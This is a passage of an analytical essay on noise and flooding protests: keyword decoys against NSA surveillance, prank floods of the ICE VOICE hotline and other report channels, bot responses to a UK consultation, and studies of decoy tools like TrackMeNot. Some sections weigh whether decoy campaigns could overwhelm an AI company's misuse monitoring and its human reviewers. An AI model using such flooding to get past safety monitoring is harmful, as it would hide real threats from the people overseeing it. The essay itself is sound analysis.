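Almost every outside expert who commented expected that the protest would not disrupt surveillance. Duncan Campbell, a Scottish journalist who had written the most recent European report on Echelon, told the press that it would have no effect on the NSA's operations. He said the agencies were used to screening out noise from enemies, and this was "noise from dissenting citizens". Wayne Madsen of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group that supported the protest's aims, predicted "a lot of laughter" at the NSA. Both remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Protesters Give Cyber-Spies an E-Earful*. Lisa Dean of the Free Congress Foundation, a conservative group that had denounced Echelon, told Balint that the system was far too powerful for a mass email to affect it.

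Others gave more specific reasons. Vranesevich (1999), in *Jam Echelon Day or Hype Media Day?*, found it implausible that a secret global surveillance system would search less cleverly than AltaVista, then a popular search engine. Byfield pointed out that the NSA knew the date in advance and could easily work around one day of technical trouble. He added that the protest might help the agency by giving it a neatly defined case study of how such a call spreads, how many people respond, and which words they think the authorities fear.

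Many of the decoys may never have reached a listening post. *Spying on the Spies* (McKay, 1999) summarized Campbell's report as concluding that the NSA "doesn't listen to everyone at once". US law also barred the agency from spying within the country, though an email between two Americans could cross a border on its way.

The forecasts were informed guesses by outsiders, and nobody has been able to check them. The Los Angeles Times found it impossible to count the protesters' emails or determine their effect, and the NSA declined to comment. "I don't think we'll ever know," said Simon Davies, the head of the campaign group Privacy International. The agency's silence is compatible with no effect, a few hours of extra work, or a larger disturbance that it had every reason to hide. Given the objections above, no effect seems most likely, but no measurement supports that judgement. Some later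 campaigns against public hotlines had effects that outsiders could see, which makes them a better test of flooding.

The protest did better as publicity. Newspapers in Los Angeles and San Diego covered it, and Mother Jones' *Gearing up for Jam Echelon Day* explained the surveillance to readers and directed them to a list of keywords. Tech Monitor called the day apparently futile as a way of thwarting the NSA but said it may have raised public awareness. It is hard to say how much of that awareness the protest created, because the European Parliament had been asking questions about Echelon since 1998, and Bob Barr, a Republican congressman and former CIA analyst, had called for hearings in Washington before Kemp's message went out.

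### The repeat of 2001

Activists held another Jam Echelon Day on 21 October 2001. The organisers, from a website called Cipherwar, published a list of 1,700 trigger words and asked people to put as many as possible into their emails, phone calls and faxes. LinuxSecurity's *Jam Echelon Day protest planned* and other advance reports described the event as an attempt to overload Echelon.

In a message that McCullagh (2001) forwarded to his mailing list as *Jam Echelon day is today, definitely not a publicity stunt*, the organisers of Jam Echelon Day wrote that they had no real intention of overloading Echelon because they recognised that this was impossible. They thought that even if every email user in the European Union sent the entire keyword list, it would hardly affect the system. As far as they could tell, Echelon did not monitor traffic within the United States, so Americans would have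 to write to European addresses, and most could not come up with even ten. They also worried that unwanted mail to European servers would hurt their cause.

The organisers said they wanted to inform the public about Echelon and get more people to consider encryption. McCullagh, a journalist, had earlier dismissed the campaign as mainly a publicity stunt, and one organiser replied that this might be true but was "not a bad thing". The organisers reported more than 30 copies of the campaign's website, in seven languages, and press coverage in more countries than they could keep track of. "All of the coverage we have garnered has been success," they wrote. After the event they called it a "rousing" success, according to LinuxSecurity (2001).

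This is a fair reply to critics who judged the day only as an act of jamming. But it is the organisers' claim about their own goal, and they offered no evidence that more people knew about Echelon or encrypted their email afterwards. Pinsent Masons' *Activists hope to raise awareness of Echelon* noted that the European Parliament had recently said it believed Echelon was operating and had advised people to encrypt confidential messages. That warning probably reached many of the same people.

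### A patent for sorting text without keywords

Both protests relied on the belief that Echelon looked for single words. *Scheme to crash US Echelon net snoop ops hatched*, a Register article apparently written about the first protest, quoted an NSA fact sheet that suggested otherwise. According to the sheet, the agency's preferred method of sorting and retrieving information used no dictionaries or keywords, only examples provided by the user. The sheet gave the number of a patent, *Method of retrieving documents that concern the same topic*.

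The method counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. With n = 5, for example, "TRAIN TIMES" contains seven n-grams, starting with "TRAIN", "RAIN " and "AIN T". The computer divides each n-gram's count by the total number of n-grams in the document to get its frequency, then subtracts that n-gram's average frequency across the whole collection. This removes fragments of phrases such as "and the", which occur everywhere and carry no information about the topic.

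The final step compares what remains with a reference document on a topic of interest. If x and y are the frequencies in the two documents, μ is the average, and the sums run over all n-grams, the score is:

similarity = Σ(x − μ)(y − μ) / √(Σ(x − μ)² × Σ(y − μ)²)

A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The user chooses the threshold above which a document counts as similar.

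If someone adds 50 characters of trigger words to a 1,000-character email about a holiday, a word list can flag it on a single match. In the n-gram comparison, the added words make up only about 5 per cent of the text, so the email still looks mostly like other emails about holidays. An email of only trigger words is a harder case, but it does not look much like a real conversation about a plot either. People who discuss a topic use many related, ordinary words, whereas the list published in 1999 jumped from Waco to Whitewater to the Israeli secret service.

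Copying makes the decoys even easier to remove. If thousands of people send the same list, their emails resemble one another more closely than anything else in the collection. In *Gauging Similarity with n-Grams* (1995), Damashek, who invented the method, describes how a user can group similar documents automatically and discard whole groups of irrelevant ones by their labels. If the list became common enough, subtracting averages would by itself remove much of it. Huffman similarly writes in *Acquaintance* that the method would have treated the computer code cluttering some test documents as background if most of the documents had contained such code.

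Damashek also tested the method on damaged text. He randomly altered about 15 per cent of the characters in a set of news articles, enough to spoil more than half of all five-character sequences. The method still grouped 17 of 20 announcements about museums and galleries together. This is only indirect evidence about the protests, because protesters added words deliberately and the test used random typing errors.

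When Huffman entered the method in a public competition for retrieval systems, it beat the median on only 3 of 50 topics in a task that simulated filtering incoming documents. This was partly because many of the documents, including newsgroup posts, were too short for reliable statistics, as many emails would have been. The method also sorted documents by topic without judging their meaning, so it could not distinguish a real plan from a coherent story about one. The Register made this point jokingly by inventing messages about heroin deliveries and hostages that Echelon might flag even if it ignored isolated words.

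The patent shows that the method existed, but not that Echelon used it. Damashek worked for the Department of Defense at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, and wrote that the technique had been used in practice for several years in "a demanding government environment". He did not name that environment or connect it with the interception of email. The Register concluded that the NSA appeared not to track keywords at all, but a fact sheet about one method cannot establish that. An agency could use a word list to select messages and then use n-grams to sort them. Christopher Simpson, a professor who had written four books on national security technology, told Balint that Echelon did scan email for words like "militia" and "AK-47".

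### Troll the NSA, Flagger and ScareMail

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began to disclose the agency's surveillance programmes, and keyword protests returned within days. Two employees of the news site BuzzFeed created a website called Troll the NSA, which asked millions of people to phone or email someone with the same script of suspicious words at the same moment on 12 June. Roll Call's *NSA Is 'Aware' of Impending Trolling* reported that the NSA's press office said it was "aware" of the plan. Mic's *PRISM Scandal* reported that about 20,000 people had shared the website, but sharing a page is much easier than sending a friend a threatening script, and nobody knows how many people sent it. On a free software mailing list, Woźniak (2013), in *Troll the NSA*, suggested that people write their own messages, because the script was "probably already on the whitelist".

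Two browser extensions then made participation automatic. Jeff Lyon, a software engineer in California, wrote Flagger over a long weekend in September. It added words such as "bomb" and "Taliban" to the address of every web page the user opened. Lyon told Mendoza (2013, *Growing backlash to government surveillance*) that he wanted "a critical mass of people flooding the Internet with noise", but would also be delighted if Flagger simply raised awareness. His website described it as a civil protest rather than a solution to unconstitutional surveillance, according to TheBlaze's *App Tries to Stick It to Gov't Spying* (2013).

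Flagger had 2,000 users by October 2013. Automation can let a small group produce many decoys. If each user opened 100 pages a day, together they would have produced 200,000 decoys a day, nearly as many as the 50,000 participants in the invented flood would have produced. But an early user pointed out in a review in the Chrome Web Store's *Flagger* listing that the extension put the same label before its keywords on every site, so the NSA could easily filter them out. Other users complained that it broke websites and locked one of them out of an email account. A later copy of the listing shows 102 users. The extension took a few days of work and got international press coverage, but there is no evidence showing whether it affected the NSA.

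Ben Grosser, an artist who taught at the University of Illinois, created ScareMail, which added a short, nonsensical story to the end of each email the user wrote in Gmail. The software built the stories from Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, replacing nouns and verbs with words from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to search social media. Each story was different, which Grosser hoped would prevent automatic filtering. This variation addressed the objection about whitelists, although the stories still came from one program and one word list.

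Grosser (2013) explained the aim of *ScareMail*: "A search that returns everything is a search that returns nothing of use." This would require a large share of all email to contain its keywords. A later copy of the Chrome Web Store listing for *ScareMail* shows 87 users, and no peak figure is available. In *Browser add-on hopes to disrupt NSA email filter* (2013), Grosser told The Daily Illini, a student newspaper, that the work was "first and foremost a work of art" and that its results were speculative because so little was known about the NSA's techniques. In the same article, the computer security professor Roy Campbell expected surveillance to continue regardless, though he welcomed the attention to the problem.

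Grosser also wanted to show that "words do not equal intent", and he could make that argument through an artwork without disrupting anything. ScareMail did well by this standard. The Guardian reported on it, at least eleven exhibitions and festivals in the United States and Europe showed it, and it won an award for network culture in Stuttgart in 2015.

### An accidental flood in 2011

One leaked document shows how a flood of useless data affected the NSA, although the flood was not a protest. In the autumn of 2011, an unknown hacker took over the Yahoo account of an Iranian the agency was monitoring and used it to send spam. The account's contacts included groups with hundreds or thousands of members. As the spam spread and other people's address books automatically added the contacts, the volume of data that Australian intelligence collected for the NSA rose sharply. After nine days the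 agency "emergency detasked", or hurriedly stopped collecting, the Iranian's contact book and those of several contacts. emptywheel's *Remarkably Timed Spamouflage, Scary Iran Plot Edition* quotes the Washington Post's report of the incident.

Noise therefore once made the NSA give up data it wanted, which counts against the prediction that a flood could have no effect. But the NSA collected the spam because it came from an account the agency had already selected. The slides that describe the incident, the NSA's *Content Acquisition Optimization*, concern collection by email address, which an email full of trigger words between two people the agency had not selected would not have set off. According to the slides, permanently storing only the address books and inboxes that belonged to the agency's targets would have reduced the volume entering its main database for such material by more than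 90 per cent.

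## Floods of false reports to hotlines and web forms

The NSA never disclosed how much work the keyword protests caused. The effects of protests against public hotlines and complaint forms are easier to study, because callers notice when nobody answers and freedom of information laws sometimes force operators to release their records. Protesters have flooded several such channels since 2017. One hotline answered fewer than 2 per cent of its calls on its worst day, while the operators of other channels kept them open and filtered out the false reports.

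### The VOICE hotline

On 26 April 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, opened a hotline for its new Victims of Immigration Crime Engagement (VOICE) office. Victims of crimes by deportable immigrants could call to ask about the offender's custody and the deportation process. ICE said on its website the number was not for reporting crimes. Immigrant advocates thought the office existed to portray immigrants as criminals.

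The hotline's launch fell on Alien Day, an annual celebration of the *Alien* films. According to NBC DFW, Alex McCoy started a Twitter campaign encouraging people to call and report extraterrestrials. McCoy, a former Marine sergeant, described his own call in Snopes' *Immigrant Crime Hotline Stalls After Barrage of Prank 'Alien' Calls* (2017). He told the operator that a UFO had abducted him, and the operator promised to make a note of it. He said he would keep calling until the office shut down.

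ICE's spokesman said that the line "was not disrupted", but Snopes called four times on the day after the launch and got a recorded message each time. An ICE official quoted in Fox News' *Illegal immigrant arrests up 32 percent under Trump* also spoke of significant delays.

The technology news site The Verge later obtained ICE's internal emails under the Freedom of Information Act. Hacking Immigration Law's *Prank Calls Brought ICE Hotline to a Standstill*, a repost of The Verge's 2018 article, reports that the office received more than 16,400 calls on the day after the launch. Just over 2,100 callers got into a queue, where some waited as long as 79 minutes, and operators answered 260 calls. The next day calls fell to about 9,400, and operators answered about 3 per cent of them, or roughly 280.

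Incoming calls fell by more than 40 per cent, but the number answered barely changed, as one would expect of a line working at full capacity. An ICE official estimated that the office would need 400 more operators if calls continued at the first day's rate. BuzzFeed News reported that six contractors staffed the hotline. If all six were on duty on the first day, answering every call at the same pace would have taken about 380 people, so the official's estimate looks reasonable.

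On the second day after the launch, operators tagged as requests for victim services only 0.6 per cent of the calls that came through, or about two calls. They tagged another 6.7 per cent as reports of crime, which the line was not meant to take. Nobody knows how many victims tried to call during those days and gave up.

The emails also help explain the public denial. One official wrote that the early thinking was to avoid public pushback, "so as to avoid growing the issue even further". Staff discussed offering crime victims to Fox News as interview subjects to balance the coverage. ICE later acknowledged "many false or 'prank' calls" in a statement quoted in Seavers's *Prank calls rendered ICE hotline mostly useless for days*. An operator has good reason to play down a flood while it lasts, so its denial is weak evidence that a campaign failed.

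The flood of calls did not last. The Week's *People are dialing Trump's illegal immigrant crime call center* reported about 4,600 accepted calls between the hotline's launch and the end of September 2017, an average of 29 a day, far below the 260 that operators had handled at the peak. More than half of the accepted calls were commentary or had nothing to do with the office's work, but the operators now had time for them. In the same period, operators referred 843 calls to local staff who worked with victims, according to ICE's *Quarterly Report* (2018).

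McCoy's stated aim was to shut the office down, and the calls did not achieve that. The hotline was still running two years later, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Immigrant Crime Hotline Is Still Causing Confusion Two Years Later*. In May 2021, President Biden's homeland security secretary planned to keep the office, according to a timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A month later ICE (2021) closed it and opened a line for all victims, whatever their immigration status or the offender's. The announcement did not mention prank calls, and the change of government explains the decision better than the calls four years earlier. The new line had an automated menu, which protects operators from some unwanted calls, but ICE did not give that as a reason for the menu.

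The second Trump administration relaunched VOICE in April 2025. The relaunched line took 897 calls in its first year, fewer than three a day, according to Rev's transcript of the *Victims Of Immigration Crime Engagement Press Conference*.

### What the call logs contain

ICE released its operators' logs of the 2017 calls. In *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, Laufer and Grupen (2022), two computer scientists at Cornell University, analysed 5,164 of these logs to study how people obfuscate. They began with a taxonomy of the ways people can attack a reporting system or use one to harm others.

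Deceptive reports work only if an operator believes them. They include swatting and "poison reports", which plant false information to damage the reporting system. People with a real problem may also exaggerate it to get priority. Laufer and Grupen classify opinions, jokes, threats against staff, hate speech and misdialled calls as abnormal reports, which do not need to fool anyone. Overloading uses up the system's capacity, for example through silent calls, recorded music or a coordinated raid.

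The remaining categories cover harm that a reporting system can do even when it works as intended. Callers may expose someone's immigration status or medical history, threaten to report a partner to control them, or start spying on their neighbours. Laufer and Grupen included these because they think some misuse of a harmful system can be legitimate, which is a question for the ethics of protest.

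A call about a UFO is abnormal and contributes to overloading, but it is not deceptive. To measure how far the false reports differed from the others, Laufer and Grupen used Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even if they share few words. A report of a flying saucer should therefore have an embedding close to that of a report of little green men, and far from that of a question about a prisoner's release date.

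Clustering software then grouped similar embeddings into topics. Seven of the topics appeared to consist of genuine reports. Many of the others were obvious spam, such as UFO sightings, political commentary, abuse of the operator, silence and music. When the researchers separated spam from genuine reports by hand and ran the software on each set, it found 34 topics in the spam and 13 in the genuine reports.

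The researchers also calculated how widely each set was spread. If vᵢ is the embedding of report i, v̄ is the average embedding of the set, and n is the number of reports, then:

average distance = (1/n) Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, v̄))

The cosine is used here in the same way as the similarity score in the NSA's patent, so a smaller distance means that a report is more similar to the average. To test how well the spam was disguised, the researchers measured its distance from the average genuine report instead of the average spam report. Well-disguised spam would be about as close to the genuine average as genuine reports are, but the VOICE spam was considerably further away.

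Spam was also longer. Genuine reports far outnumbered spam among entries under 150 words, but the share of spam rose sharply above that length. Laufer and Grupen took this as a sign that callers wanted to waste the operators' time. The spam covered many more topics than the genuine reports but was only slightly more spread out. They concluded that callers used similar wording within each topic, probably because they were following the same online campaigns.

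The findings about the length and similar wording of the entries need some qualification. One log entry quoted by Talking Points Memo mentions a green-skinned alien outside "his house", meaning the caller's, and the third person suggests that operators wrote the entries. If so, an entry's length shows how much the operator wrote down and only indirectly how long the caller talked, and some of the similar wording may be the operators' own. Another result in the study also fits poorly with the idea that the spam was uniformly worded. The researchers divided the spam and the genuine reports separately into anything from 1 to 100 groups, and the spam was more loosely grouped every time.

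Sorting the logs by hand creates a more serious problem, because a false report that fooled the person sorting them would have counted as genuine. The study therefore counts only recognisable fakes and cannot estimate how many convincing ones ICE received. The reports counted as genuine were also not necessarily true. Splinter's *This Is What It Looks Like* found that hundreds of callers had secretly accused acquaintances, neighbours and relatives, often over petty grievances, and that these accusations reached ICE despite the flood of spam.

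Laufer and Grupen suggested that humour is more likely to spread on social media but may be less effective as obfuscation. The claim about spread is plausible, but it is a conjecture because they did not measure how the campaign spread. The pun on "alien" conveyed what to do in a single word and made doing it fun. It also made the calls easy to identify, because people have to recognise a joke for it to work.

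In VOICE's first days, obvious joke calls still took up operators' time and kept other callers waiting, because an operator had to answer the phone before hearing the joke. When reports are written, software can group a thousand about UFOs and set them aside before anyone reads them. Laufer and Grupen expected more harm from false reports that resemble true ones, and warned in 2022 that language models might produce these in large numbers.

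### Other apps, forms and complaint lines

The flood of false reports to VOICE is the best documented of its kind. The accounts of the next six cases rely mainly on press coverage and the operators' own statements, and several operators never published a count.

On 31 May 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Dallas police asked the public to submit videos of illegal activity through an app called iWatch Dallas. K-pop fans sent clips of their favourite performers instead. The police announced the same day that the app was temporarily down because of technical difficulties. The timing suggests the fans were responsible, but the police did not confirm it.

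Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, ran a website for anonymous tips about breaches of a state law that took effect on 1 September 2021. The law allowed private citizens to sue anyone who helped a woman get an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. Protesters sent invented tips, some of them with automated scripts. The site soon went offline, but mainly because its host, GoDaddy, decided that it broke the rules on collecting information about people without their consent. A second company raised similar objections, and the group redirected the site's address to its main website.

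A Missouri case comes closest to showing that false reports can shut down a form. In March 2023 the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an online form for complaints about gender-transition treatment. People filled it with invented stories and the script of *Bee Movie*, and in April the form disappeared from his website. No law required Bailey to offer the form, and he could pursue the issue by other means.

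A 2024 Utah law restricted transgender people's use of bathrooms in government buildings and required the state auditor, John Dougall, to accept complaints about public bodies that failed to comply. He received more than 10,000 in about a week and said that none appeared legitimate. Dougall made it clear that he had never wanted the task, but the law gave him no choice, and he kept the form open.

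Scotland's police received 7,152 online reports, many of them anonymous, in the first week after a new hate crime law took effect on 1 April 2024. They recorded 240 hate crimes, about 3 per cent of that number. The other reports included complaints about politicians and celebrities meant to show that the law was absurd, as well as reports from people who sincerely believed that they had witnessed a crime. The number of reports fell to 1,832 in the second week.

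In January 2025 the US government's personnel office gave federal employees an email address for reporting disguised diversity programmes. The Department of Education followed in February with a public web form about diversity practices in schools. Calls to flood both channels spread on social media, but neither agency published a count of false reports, and their effect is unknown. In April a federal court restricted the department's use of the web form in a case brought by teachers' unions and civil liberties lawyers.

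### Bots in a public consultation

Protesters took part in all these floods, though a few of them used scripts. A case that drew wide attention in October 2026 shows that one unknown sender may be able to cause such a flood with automation alone. In late 2023 the British government consulted the public on its plans to restrict smoking and vaping. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reported 118,756 responses and attributed 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, to bots.

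Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath used a freedom of information request to find out what the bots had sent, and published the results in a short report in *Tobacco Control*. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the 90,835 flagged responses answered just three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9 per cent of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the government had counted the flagged responses, 81.3 per cent of all respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, although 79.6 per cent of the remaining respondents supported them.

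The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first documented case of its kind in public health. Several news reports, including Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (2026), went further and described the senders as AI bots. But Maani and Gilmore did not identify the technology, and ticking three boxes does not require a language model. Every flagged response left the free-text fields empty, so the case contains no generated text.

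The responses were easy to catch for other reasons. Many were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses, and the data did not match the path a person would take through the form. The department discarded them all, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The department refused to release the technical data behind its decision, so Maani and Gilmore could not check whether it had also discarded real people's answers. They also could not tell who was responsible, although they thought the scale and uniformity of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign.

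Older campaigns needed many real people to flood a consultation with responses. Maani and Gilmore mention a British consultation on plain cigarette packaging in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that about a quarter of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian consultation on vaping reforms contained text from a template. Officials can group such responses by their shared wording and still recognise that real people chose to send them.

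Generated text would weaken that method. The vaping form had 27 text boxes of up to 300 words each, and the department used software to group individuals' answers by their most characteristic words. A language model could fill every box differently for each invented respondent, at very little cost. The form's operator could then rely less on repeated wording and would need other evidence, such as how and from where the responses arrived. The number of responses would also no longer indicate how many people were behind them. Maani said that such campaigns could make "a handful of powerful interests" look like a mass movement, and that nobody knows about the ones that escape detection.

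Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told The Guardian that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. A sudden surge of responses may also be sincere. The Critic rejected the charge that lobbyists had hijacked a European consultation on vape taxes, which drew 18,480 responses. The magazine argued that people respond when a policy affects their daily lives, and that 4.6 million had answered a European consultation on daylight saving time in 2018 without any conspiracy.

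The bots in the British case were supposed to pass as real opinions and change the result, which makes them closer to Laufer and Grupen's poison reports than to prank calls. Whoever sent them had no obvious interest in making the consultation unworkable, which is the aim of a noise campaign. The consultation would have been hard to shut down in any case. Black (2026), a Welsh councillor, writes in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* that governments and councils have to consult the public if they want to avoid legal challenges.

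### Which conditions recur

The table compares the eight cases. "Closed" means that the operator withdrew the channel, not that it was busy for a time.

| Channel | Who could submit | Who read the reports | Volume | Operator's response | Closed, and why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOICE hotline, 2017 | Anyone with a phone | Hotline operators | 16,400 calls in one day | Tagged pranks; denied disruption | Only in 2021, after a change of government |
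| Dallas police app, 2020 | Anyone with the app | Police | Not published | Announced technical difficulties | Temporarily; noise likely but unconfirmed |
| Texas abortion tip site, 2021 | Anyone online | Anti-abortion group | No reliable count | Looked for a new host | Yes; hosting companies' rules |
| Missouri transgender-care form, 2023 | Anyone online | Attorney general's office | Not published | Removed the form | Yes; noise the likely cause |
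| UK vaping consultation, 2023 | Anyone online | Software, then officials | 90,835 bot responses of 118,756 | Discarded them | No; ended on schedule |
| Scottish hate crime reports, 2024 | Anyone, even anonymously | Police | 7,152 in the first week | Assessed them; recorded 240 crimes | No |
| Utah bathroom complaint form, 2024 | Anyone online | State auditor's office | Over 10,000 in about a week | Dismissed the false complaints | No; required by law |
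| US diversity-reporting channels, 2025 | Federal employees (email); the public (web form) | Not disclosed | Not published | No detailed account | Court order restricted the web form; effect of noise unknown |

Floods of false reports probably closed a channel in Missouri permanently and one in Dallas briefly. They also made VOICE almost useless for at least two days. All three channels were open to anyone and took almost no effort to use. The same was true of the channels in Utah and Scotland, which survived, so open intake makes a flood possible but does not determine its outcome.

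False reports cause more disruption when people have to handle them, especially if they must deal with each one as it arrives. This is why 16,400 phone calls paralysed VOICE, while a department with software to sort its responses could discard 90,835 of them. In Scotland, an intermediate case, the police had to spend time assessing the reports, but a queued report did not stop anyone else from submitting one.

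The fewer genuine reports a channel attracts, the less its operator loses by abandoning it. In Scotland, the channel that received the false reports also brought in 240 recorded crimes in a week, and the British consultation had nearly 28,000 valid responses. In Utah, Dougall found no legitimate complaints but still could not remove the form. Missouri differs from these cases because the operator had little to lose by dropping the channel and was free to do so.

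Political exposure makes a channel a target and gives the press a reason to report on the flood, which brings in more participants. It can also make giving in embarrassing for the channel's operator. The president had promised VOICE in front of Congress, and ICE preferred to deny the problem and wait. In Texas, the exposure put pressure on a third party, GoDaddy, which had its own reputation and rules to consider.

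All of these judgements rest on eight well-known cases, a biased sample that can suggest how a flood works but not how often one succeeds. Journalists write about floods that are funny, large or apparently successful, not about a few hundred joke reports that a clerk quickly deletes from a little-known form. Convincing fakes are missing from the record altogether. Organisers have reason to exaggerate a flood's effect and operators have reason to understate it, and only at VOICE did internal documents allow anyone to check.

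An AI company shares some of the conditions that made VOICE vulnerable. Hundreds of millions of people can send it text at little or no cost, real threats are a tiny share of what it receives, and human reviewers make the difficult decisions. But its users generally have accounts, so it can look at their earlier conversations and ban them, whereas ICE often knew little more about a caller than what the caller said. Software also examines messages before any person does. It would probably filter out jokes about UFOs, and a campaign would need enough decoys that got through to fill the review capacity described earlier.

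AI companies face political pressure from both sides. Users objected to scanning in August 2025, while the shooting in Tumbler Ridge led to demands that OpenAI report more people. A company that abandoned its monitoring because of a protest would have to answer for the next attack that a reviewer might have caught. Missouri's attorney general faced no comparable risk when his form disappeared.

Pranksters kept real callers off the VOICE line, and a victim who hung up after 79 minutes may never have called back. A chatbot can handle many conversations at once, so decoys would not prevent the company from receiving a real threat. The flagged conversation would stay in the queue, where a reviewer could still find it, though possibly too late to help anyone.

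## Experiments on separating decoys from real activity

A decoy takes up a reviewer's time only if the initial screening software fails to recognise it. Researchers have measured how well software can recognise decoys, mostly by studying browser extensions that mix fake searches, video views or advertisement clicks into one person's record. The developers of these extensions wanted to stop companies from profiling users, not to exhaust human reviewers, but those companies faced much the same sorting problem that an AI company would face in a noise campaign.

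### Hiding searches with TrackMeNot

In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search records of 650,000 users under pseudonyms, but some users had typed enough personal information to be identified. TrackMeNot, a free Firefox extension, appeared that August. Its creators, Howe and Nissenbaum (2008), describe it as a way to hide a user's searches among automatically generated decoys.

The extension starts with a list of search terms taken from news feeds and popular searches. It picks one at random, waits, and sends it to the search engine, sometimes in a shortened form or as part of a burst of related searches. It then replaces older entries in the list with words from the results page. Because it also reads the results of the user's own searches, the list gradually moves towards subjects the user looks up.

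In 2010 Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search engine could separate decoy searches from real ones. People who install a privacy tool are unlikely to let researchers record all their searches, so Peddinti and Saxena used search records that AOL had published. They chose 60 users with varied habits and took three months of each user's searches. They treated the first two months as the history a search engine would already have, and replayed the last month through a browser running TrackMeNot, which generates decoys. They also ran a separate copy of TrackMeNot for a week to collect 42,334 sample decoys. They then trained standard classifiers on the words in the users' older searches and in these sample decoys.

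On average, the classifiers recognised 48.88 per cent of the real searches and mistook only 0.02 per cent of the decoys for real ones. They found every real search for some users and fewer than one in ten for others. The average somewhat overstates what a search engine could achieve, because it takes the best result from three classifiers and a search engine would not know in advance which one to trust. A simpler classifier, naive Bayes, recognised only about 21 per cent of real searches on average across all 60 users.

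In a side test with one user, sending decoys more often did not hide the real searches any better. One of the classifiers found 56.25 per cent of them whether TrackMeNot sent ten decoys a minute or one every two minutes. Access to the user's own search history mattered much more. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on someone else's searches, the classifiers recognised none of the user's real ones. Methods that grouped similar searches without labelled examples also failed, putting real searches and decoys in the same group.

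These error rates are good enough for advertising. A search engine could keep only the searches that the classifier accepts, losing nearly all the decoys and about half of the real searches, and still learn a lot about the user. But a misuse monitor that filtered its flags with the same error rates would discard 51 of every 100 real threats.

Peddinti and Saxena concluded that a search classified as real is very likely to be real, but this depends on the number of decoys. If a user makes 30 searches a month while the extension sends one decoy a minute, or 43,200 a month, then at the average error rates the classifier would accept about 15 real searches and 9 decoys. More than a third of the searches it accepted would be fake.

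Later studies also found weaknesses. Peddinti and Saxena (2014), in *Web search query privacy*, reached the same conclusion about TrackMeNot and also tested anonymising networks. Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz analysed six tools that hide searches among decoys and, according to Houssiau et al. in *Web Privacy*, found that every one had flaws that could expose sensitive information about the user.

*Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (Balsa, 2023) later set out a general framework for judging such tools. The framework assumes that the operator knows how the tool works, can run copies of it, and tries to undo its effect. This is realistic for any publicly distributed tool, because the operator can download it too, as Peddinti and Saxena did to get their sample decoys. Balsa also points out that fake activity need not make a service less useful to the person who sends it, but that more privacy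 then requires more fake traffic, which someone has to generate and carry.

Some developers have replied that they never promised strong privacy. Houssiau et al. report that some, including TrackMeNot's creators, describe their aim as a protest against large-scale data collection. *TrackMeNot* (2011), a paper on a redesigned version, describes the early versions as "fairly simplistic in design". The extension received its last update in November 2019, according to *The search engine deceiver* (2025).

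### Why random searches left topics visible

A search engine can detect a user's interests without identifying each decoy if the real searches still stand out. In *Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2017) tested whether random searches could hide a user's interest in a sensitive topic from Google. Their scripts ran search sessions on 11 topics, including bankruptcy, divorce and anorexia. At intervals, each script sent a "probe", a neutral search whose wording fitted several topics equally well. If adverts for bankruptcy lawyers began to appear beside the probe, Google had presumably detected the user's interest in bankruptcy. The study collected 21,861 probes from three registered users and one anonymous user.

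The researchers scored each session with a likelihood ratio, the same quantity that measured the value of a check in the flooding arithmetic. In simplified form:

score = |log (P(observations | interest in the topic) / P(observations | other interests))|

A score of 0 means the adverts give no more reason to suspect the sensitive topic than any other. The table shows median scores, multiplied by 100, at the last probe of a session for five of the topics. The columns give the number of random searches the script added after each sensitive one.

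| Topic | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bankruptcy | 48 | 45 | 38 | 49 |
| Diabetes | 38 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Disability | 33 | 32 | 36 | 8 |
| Divorce | 68 | 6 | 50 | 29 |
| Being gay | 19 | 70 | 64 | 59 |

Random searches gave no consistent protection. Diabetes was about as easy to detect as before, and being gay became easier to detect at every level of noise. Divorce became almost undetectable with one random search but detectable again with two, which looks more like chance than a working defence. Clicking on irrelevant or random results did not help consistently either.

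Unrelated noise can leave a topic exposed because it barely changes the combined likelihood ratio. Suppose a user makes three searches, each five times as likely to come from someone facing bankruptcy as from someone else. If the searches count as independent evidence, together they multiply the odds of bankruptcy by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A search for football results is about equally likely from either person, so its ratio is close to 1, and adding nine such searches leaves the total at about 125. The added searches cut the share about bankruptcy from 100 to 25 per cent, which would mislead a system that looked only at shares.

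The same reasoning applies to an AI company's monitoring. A hundred questions about recipes would not hide a threat in the same account, because the monitor can judge the threat on its own. But the decoys in a noise campaign resemble threats, so they take up reviewers' attention that would otherwise go to real ones.

Mac Aonghusa and Leith could not see Google's records, so they used only the adverts to infer what Google had learned. They treat the score as the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, but one score in the study reached 123 per cent. The scores are therefore safer to use as a rough scale for comparing sessions. Another defence in the same study performed better, so the negative result applies to random noise, not to obfuscation in general.

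### De-Harpo and the search for participants

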